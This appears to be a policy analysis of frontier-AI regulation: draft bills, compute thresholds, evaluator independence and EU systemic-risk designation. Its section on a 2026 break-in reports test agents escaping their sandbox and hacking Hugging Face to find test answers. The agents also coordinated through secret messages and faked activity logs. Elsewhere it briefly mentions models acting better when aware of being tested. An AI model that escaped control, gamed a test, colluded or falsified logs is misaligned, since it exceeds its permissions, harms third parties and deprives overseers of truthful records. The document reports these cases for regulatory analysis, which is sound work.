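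Anthropic listed several ways to stop a dangerous model but did not choose among them. In one, a government agency could act if the developer had skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to rely on those findings rather than its own view of the risk.

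The draft bill that leaked in October is weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

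The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that a judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to issue the order, not the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court would defer to neither. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. However, Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

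Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that it put the framework's ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and answers that circulating a bill amounts to asking for it and that this one shows what Anthropic would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

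### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a third proposal, would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release. OpenAI published it on 2 June. Its authorship is easy to mistake because the Institute for Security and Technology, a think-tank, published a copy under the same title 16 days later, with annotations by the institute's Fatima Faisal Khan.

OpenAI's proposal sets no compute threshold. It would require CAISI evaluations of "the most capable frontier models" once the centre has the staff and equipment, and it leaves lawmakers to decide which models those are. CAISI would test both the model's abilities and its safeguards, then recommend improvements. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without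 penalty.

An earlier bill was stricter. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Crossing the threshold would have led directly to a government test, with no presumption for the developer to rebut.

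OpenAI's blueprint is a policy paper, not a bill. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was a productive step and that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
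| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Developer, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | In committee, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Developer and an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option | Company proposal, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | None given in Hashim's account | Registered evaluator | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Leaked October 2026, revision promised |
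| OpenAI's blueprint | None specified | Developer, CAISI and certified assessors | Nobody before release | Company proposal, June 2026 |

### Evaluators that depend on their clients

Critics of private evaluation worry most about who pays for it. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for evaluators. These rules prevent a developer from withholding this year's fee over a bad report, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. An evaluator that earned its income equally from three of them would lose a third of it if one left.

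Under Anthropic's draft, the problem would be worse because evaluators would need no licence. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The FRONTIER Act handles this better. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless one could lose its licence without owing the victims anything. Without that protection, though, few organisations might be willing to do the work.

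Khan suggests that the government could assess the models itself. Federal agencies use private assessors for cloud computing services because there are many services to check, but one public team may be enough for five AI developers. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends licensed verifiers because they can change their methods without Congress rewriting technical standards. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, hopes that competition will produce better methods. But a public team could also update its methods, and competition improves quality only if the clients want a demanding test.

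A more promising remedy, from Anthropic's own framework, is to pay evaluators from a common industry fund and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Developers would still bear the cost, but an evaluator would no longer lose work by giving a developer bad news. This would particularly suit high-stakes tests, where a small loss of rigour could hide a dangerous capability.

### How much danger justifies stopping a model

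The figures of $1 billion and 50 people, which headlines about Anthropic's draft focused on, are not unusual. California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess, and the FRONTIER Act uses them for emergency orders. The draft's test is harder to meet mainly because it covers fewer kinds of harm and requires the government to prove its case in court before it can act.

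The requirement that the risk be imminent could also matter more than the figures. Suppose evaluators estimate that a model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, but nobody could point to an attack that was about to happen. Capability tests usually produce this kind of evidence, because they show what a model could help someone do, not who is planning to do it. The FRONTIER Act is a little more flexible because it requires a "present or impending" risk, and a court might accept that a risk is present as soon as the dangerous model is available.

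Hashim reports another objection, from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Under the draft, the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to stop a model than it is now, because it would override state law.

The main argument for a high bar is that governments can abuse a power to block models. The June order gave Anthropic an obvious reason to worry about this, and the company proposes in its framework that an agency treat equally capable models alike. The concern justifies written reasons, short time limits and a quick appeal, all of which the FRONTIER Act provides. The concern is a weaker reason to make officials wait for a judge when an evaluator has already found an imminent danger.

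### Models released before anyone has tested them

OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite problem, because CAISI would have no power to stop a release even after a terrible result. Khan writes that the "mandatory" evaluation is therefore closer to advice. Publicity and liability may be enough to discipline a developer for ordinary harms, but they cannot undo a catastrophe.

The deadline weakens the test further. Suppose the law gives CAISI 60 days, and CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model. They can test four models in that time. If six arrive in the same week, two may go on sale untested, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model in a busy week. Khan proposes a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, an extra 30 days would be enough to test all six.

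OpenAI wants to avoid a single government gatekeeper, and a deadline protects developers from an agency that is slow, underfunded or hostile. The extension would protect them almost as well, because it would also end on a fixed date. More money would help too. Khan estimates that the House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks the centre will have more trouble matching industry salaries than paying for computing power.

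The FRONTIER Act could also allow a company to release an untested model. A verifier has to report every six months, not before each release, so a company could receive a good report in January and release a much more capable model in February. The verifier must send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that its earlier conclusion no longer holds, but it needs time to test the new model before deciding that. The bill would also take time to start working. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and licensed a verifier immediately afterwards, the largest developers would have another year to hire one.

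## Capable models trained below the threshold

When a law uses training compute to trigger evaluation, nobody has a duty to test a model below the threshold. That mattered little while the most capable models also took the most compute to train. But developers can now improve a model in several ways that add little or nothing to its measured training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

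### How a model can improve without crossing the threshold

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. In Mertens and colleagues' data, methods shared across the field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 over 29 months, or about 2.3 a year. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell faster, by a factor of about five a year. At those rates, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the 10^26 threshold in five to ten months, and one that takes 10^27 would do so in 17 to 33 months.

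Those data end in March 2025, and progress has probably sped up since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers all causes of progress, including larger training runs, so it does not measure the compute saved by better methods.

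Reasoning training, which is mostly reinforcement learning on problems with long solutions, raises ability with even less compute. In a 2025 critique of compute-based policy, Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems it rose from 50% to 95%.

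American and European rules count this extra training but give every operation the same weight. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations reaches 8.8 × 10^25 after 10% more training, still below 10^26. The GPQA gain is about 1.29 in the logarithm of the odds. Mertens and colleagues report a gain of 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer would have needed roughly 40 times as much pre-training to match the GPQA gain. The comparison is loose, because their figure comes from a different benchmark and o1 also benefited from longer reasoning when it answered.

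Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* about pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks.

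| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. A rule that counted only pre-training compute would have flagged GPT-4.5 before o3, the stronger model.

This gap may shrink. Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning to improve reasoning was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. If those rates continued, reinforcement learning would soon make up most of the total compute and could put many models over the threshold. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero already used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, and it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

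With distillation, much of the computation behind a model goes into training its teacher, which may not count towards the student's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Even the 60% saving in Pistillo and Villalobos's data would reduce a run of 2 × 10^26 operations to 8 × 10^25, below the American threshold. Distillation is also common. Meta, for example, used a much larger model, Behemoth, to train its smaller Llama 4 models.

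Counting rules may also miss work that prepares the training material. Generating synthetic data for the model phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget. Kimi K2's developer used models to generate practice environments, including tasks, tools and marking schemes. The EU count excludes reward models, which OpenAI researchers partly credited for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

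Tools can make a model more capable without further training. OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes Claude models far better at programming by connecting them to other software and databases. Customers can also add their own tools, which the developer may never have tested with the model.

Epoch AI still thinks compute can help regulators choose which models to examine, and expects new capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. But the compute that regulators count may account for less and less of a model's capability. If pre-training methods were the only ones improving, regulators could periodically update the threshold. Adjusting for several techniques at once is much harder when nobody knows how much each contributes or how they interact.

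### Anthropic's disclosure

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate how many capable models fall below the threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tended to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training.

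McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the models below the threshold. The strongest models may still be above it. In a LessWrong comment, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models took more than 10^26 operations to train, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models took less.

Nesov also suggests that Fable 5 may have been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that methods introduced since its pre-training have roughly tripled effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If both guesses are right, a developer using the new methods could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. That model would fall just outside the laws, which cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

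Neither Chinese report explains whether Anthropic counted synthetic data, so some totals might be higher under EU rules. Outsiders also cannot check the claim. The claim makes Anthropic's researchers look unusually efficient, but McCandlish used it to argue for regulating more of the company's models. He expects the lower threshold that Anthropic supports to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

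Kaplan went further than McCandlish. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments and synthetic data, but the size of its largest run would no longer indicate how capable its models were.

Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases that model. Anthropic still has company-wide duties if it has trained any model above the threshold. But a new company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable those models were.

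The disclosure matters less in the EU, where a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is still at five times the threshold. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which implies that some Claude models fall between that threshold and the higher one.

His statement also weakens the argument that new dangers will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained below a compute threshold that a few models had already crossed in 2025.

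Models trained with less compute can also behave worse or be easier to misuse. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic's audits of four of its own models also found more misbehaviour in the smaller ones. On a misalignment scale where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

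### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on cybersecurity with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. It had already released one of them to the public. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, describes how the models escaped.

The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software linking their isolated test environment to the internet. Once outside, they inferred that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They combined several vulnerabilities, obtained credentials, took over outside computers and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

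Most skilled hackers could have used the techniques in the attack, according to Hugging Face, but no human could have worked as fast. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Running 700 agents instead of one adds nothing to a model's training compute, so no one could have predicted from that figure what the agents would manage together.

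The incident became public because OpenAI disclosed it. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He may have meant a threshold of harm or of compute, and others have cited the fact that OpenAI was still testing the models.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

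1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

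The harm was too limited for any of the first three to apply. No account of the break-in mentions a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. A spokesperson for the emergency office also told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

The fourth kind is harder to rule out because it requires no injury and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests designed to bring out deception may not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. But the state would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

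Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. But incident reporting under SB 53 is not limited to released models, and one of these models was already public. OpenAI's other request would have made more difference. It asked the state to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, with no minimum for injuries or damage.

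The compute threshold may also have exempted the incident from reporting. All four kinds of reportable incident involve a frontier model, so if both models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report what they did. According to IT之家, McCandlish blamed reliance on that threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. But he also said that Anthropic cannot know how other developers train their models, and outside analysts estimated in 2025 that some recent OpenAI models exceeded 10^26 operations.

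The definition of harm is therefore the main reason OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, whatever the models' training compute. Even if California had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report it.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident was broader and included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so it would not have covered the break-in either if both models were below that threshold.

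In November, California published a report on its AI safety laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's announcement of the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not single out one cause of the gap. The report's recommendations include broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. Broader reporting would address which kinds of harm are covered, and independent testing would address the stage of development. Baseline standards could bring in models trained with less compute if the Legislature applied them to every developer instead of only those above a threshold.

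The governor has also signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on verification bodies and auditors that did not become law in 2025. They could help supply the independent testers.

### Designation in the EU

The AI Act provides a way to regulate capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can use a five-step process to designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

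1. The Commission opens a case on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must explain its reasons and describe the relevant facts.
2. The AI Office gathers evidence, if necessary by evaluating the model itself.
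3. The Commission assesses the model against the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
4. If the Commission designates the model, the provider takes on the same duties as for a model above the threshold.
5. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

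For example, a company might use distillation to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With the right tools, the model is as good at hacking as the leading models.

| Annex XIII criterion | The example model | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 50 billion | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | 20 trillion tokens | Not clearly |
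| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Kinds of input and output | Text and code | Not clearly |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Equals the leading models at hacking | Yes |
| Reach in the EU market | 12,000 registered business users | Yes |
| Number of registered end users | 300,000 | Possibly |

Under the criterion on market reach, the Commission also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This helps identify popular commercial models trained below the compute threshold, but it may miss open models because people who download them may not register with anyone.

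Three of the seven criteria in the Annex are parameters, data and compute, which will often make a small but capable model look harmless. The Annex does not assign weights to the criteria, so the Commission could give more weight to test results. But capability tests are uncertain, and below the threshold the Commission bears the burden of proof. If the evidence is unclear, a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP stays in the systemic-risk class, while one at 9 × 10^24 stays out.

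By early December 2026, no designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP and no alert from the panel had become public. The panel is still new and met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described recent incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement. Those incidents involved leading developers, whose models are probably above the threshold.

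### Finding capable models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk only if someone notices the model. A provider that expects its model to stay below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission. Most providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and show it to the AI Office on request, but providers of free and open models are exempt unless the models have systemic risk. The Office may therefore know least about models that anyone can download and modify.

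California has even less information, because SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

Testing every model below the threshold would be expensive, but it becomes better value as the number of dangerous models there grows. In the earlier example of 200 models, only one of the 160 below the threshold was dangerous, and finding it would have taken about 178 tests on average. If better methods raised the number of dangerous models below the threshold to four, testing all 160 would find 3.6 of them on average, or one for every 44 tests, and produce 15.6 false alarms. Six of the 40 models above the threshold would still be dangerous, and finding each would take only about seven tests.

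A regulator could narrow the search by using published benchmark scores to choose which models to test. If it chose 40 of the 160 models this way, including three of the four dangerous ones, it would find one dangerous model for about every 13 tests. But developers choose which results to publish, and a model that is dangerous only with particular tools, or at only one skill, may have unremarkable scores on broad benchmarks.

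Published scores don't help with models that developers use only internally. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, almost seven points more than Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was also unreleased.

Outside evaluators can sometimes examine internal models and research, but may not be free to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The same concern will make it hard to identify capable models below a threshold, because the methods that let a developer train them with so little compute are among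 its most valuable secrets.

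## Changing the threshold or what it measures

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold less accurate every year. Developers keep spending more on training, so more models cross the threshold, including many that are far behind the leaders. Better methods also let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so dangerous abilities appear in models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the trailing models, but it would exclude more of the dangerous ones too.

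Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the start of 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it will be 256 times as high by the start of 2028. If better methods make compute 2.3 times as effective each year, as in Mertens and colleagues' data, the same amount will be about 28 times as effective by then. A 2028 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then be much further behind the leading models than a 2024 model trained with the same compute, but as capable as a 2024 model trained with 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

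Whether the threshold has become too low or too high depends on the law's purpose. The EU compares each model with the most advanced ones, and by that standard 10^25 operations would be too low by 2028. For a law against a fixed harm, such as help with a known biological weapon, the threshold would become too high, because an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take less than 10^25 within three years.

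### How many models will cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They first estimated how fast the total compute used for AI would grow. Past training runs suggested 6.3-fold growth a year, while an analysis of chip supply and company spending suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

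Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Models released in 2023 took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total to train, and about 90% of that went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that this pattern would continue. They drew models at random from each size range until they had used up the compute assigned to that range, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with different growth rates and different shares for the largest model.

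| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These are running totals, and they grow faster each year. The median for 10^25 rises by 22 models in 2025 and by 48 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 count by Epoch AI of 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but within the forecast range. The comparison covers only the first months of a four-year forecast, so it is weak evidence about 2028.

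The forecast also matched the real counts for 2020 to 2023, but that is a weak test because the researchers fitted their method to data from those years. Their database includes only notable models, so it probably misses some. But the EU would not regulate every model in the forecast, because developers offer some only in other countries, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.

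The projected counts for 10^26 look less reliable than those for 10^25. They depend on developers continuing to put most of their training compute into runs close to the largest, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train. If other leading developers have done the same, the actual count could be near the bottom of the projected range even if the models are as capable as expected.

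### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act (consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk) requires it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

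The Article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change the threshold, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch models with a fixed level of ability, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the leading models. The phrase "state of the art" and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities both favour the second aim, so the Commission would probably raise the threshold if it acted.

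The Commission can also supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. This power may be more valuable than the power to change the threshold, because providers would know from a published benchmark what they have to show in a rebuttal. As of 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text, the Commission had not changed the 10^25 figure.

California gives its executive much less power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Legislature replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed but the governor vetoed, would have given the power to a state agency, whose yearly regulations would have needed only a board's approval.

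The Department's report has to recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* page lists what it must consider, including the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. The Department must also aim for definitions that:

- let developers know before training or release whether the law will cover them;
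- are simple to apply;
- can be verified by someone other than the developer.

The first report is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed as of August 2026. The California Department of Technology has asked the public for input, and its notice, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, explains that the definition of a frontier developer should apply to those "themselves at the frontier". If a developer crossed 10^26 long after the leaders did, that would be a reason to raise the threshold.

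California's November report on AI safety came from a different process, which the governor began by executive order. The governor's announcement does not mention the 10^26 threshold, but it recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would depend on how a developer uses its models in research, so the state could apply it without measuring the size of any training run.

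### The dispute over 10^25

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP became a public argument in October 2026, when Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

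Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that established companies could absorb the added costs more easily than smaller firms could. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

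Falling compute prices support his "eventually". By Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^25 FLOP of compute will cost about $1.6 million by the end of 2028, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning also forecast far more models above 10^25 FLOP by then, although one company may own several of them.

Anthropic answers that a threshold of 10^26 already misses powerful models, including many of its own. This also weakens the comparison with 10^27. That figure may be right for the largest training runs, but some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that compute. The lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, as McCandlish expects, but Anthropic can comply for a dozen models more easily than a start-up can for one.

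Both sides have a point about using compute alone, but a law can pair the lower threshold with a financial test or a rebuttal. According to a California State Assembly analysis, California added its revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Anthropic's June framework also has a financial test. The table shows which of four imaginary developers would have duties under each design.

| Developer and model | 10^26 alone | 10^25 alone | 10^25 with a financial test | 10^25 with an easy rebuttal |
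|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, mediocre model, 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Only until it rebuts |
| Start-up, leading model, 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large company, leading model, 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large company, mediocre model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until it rebuts |

A threshold of 10^26 alone does worst here, because it covers the large company's mediocre model and misses both leading ones. Adding a financial test to 10^25 meets Sacks's objection, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. Allowing rebuttals would sort all four models correctly in the end, but only if the start-up can afford one, and a company that spent $2 million on training will not want to spend another $1 million proving that its model is mediocre.

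A cheap rebuttal would change the earlier cost comparison, in which applications at $1 million each were not worth making to avoid light duties. Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2026 imply 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26. Suppose light duties cost $200,000 per model, a quick benchmark test costs $50,000, and 40 of the 53 models leave the class by passing it.

- Without a rebuttal, the duties cost 53 × $200,000 = $10.6 million.
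- With one, the tests cost 53 × $50,000 = $2.65 million and the duties for the remaining 13 models cost $2.6 million, or $5.25 million together.

Rebutting the presumption with a quick test of general ability halves the cost, but the test can miss a model with one dangerous skill. A regulator should therefore keep the power to call such a model back for evaluation.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier" as the firms entering the market become more capable. The need for updates does not by itself imply a higher or lower threshold, which is one reason to consider measuring something other than training compute.

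### Effective compute

Effective compute would correct for better algorithms. With 2024 as the base year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods compared with 2024

If training methods become 2.3 times as efficient each year, methods in 2026 are about 5.3 times as efficient as in 2024. A 2026 model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations then has an effective compute of 2.1 × 10^26, so it would cross a threshold of 10^26 if the threshold measured effective compute instead of actual operations, as it does now.

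Epoch AI estimates such efficiency gains by combining a capability index with data on training compute, then using statistics to work out how much of the progress at the frontier came from more compute and how much from better software. The estimate depends on released models, so it always lags behind the newest methods.

A regulator could use one efficiency figure for the whole field and publish it in advance. In practice this means lowering the ordinary threshold on a schedule:

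| Year | Ordinary compute equal to 10^26 in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 |
| 2025 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 8.2 × 10^24 |

Developers would know before training whether they were over the threshold, and the rule would be no easier to game than the present one. The schedule also gives some support to Anthropic's number, since anyone who thought 10^26 was right in 2024 should want a threshold close to 10^25 by 2027. But the schedule uses an average, and efficiency varies widely between developers. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as the field's could train a model with 10^25 operations in 2026 and stay under the limit, although the model's true effective compute would be 1.6 × 10^26.

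An alternative to a field-wide schedule is to estimate the efficiency of each developer's methods separately. That would be more accurate if developers were honest, but they would have an incentive to describe their methods as ordinary, and they would closely guard the evidence that could prove otherwise. Developers could compare small training runs with a standard recipe beforehand, but some methods help only at large scale. A field-wide schedule is the better legal rule, even though it misses the most efficient developers.

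### A threshold that follows the leader

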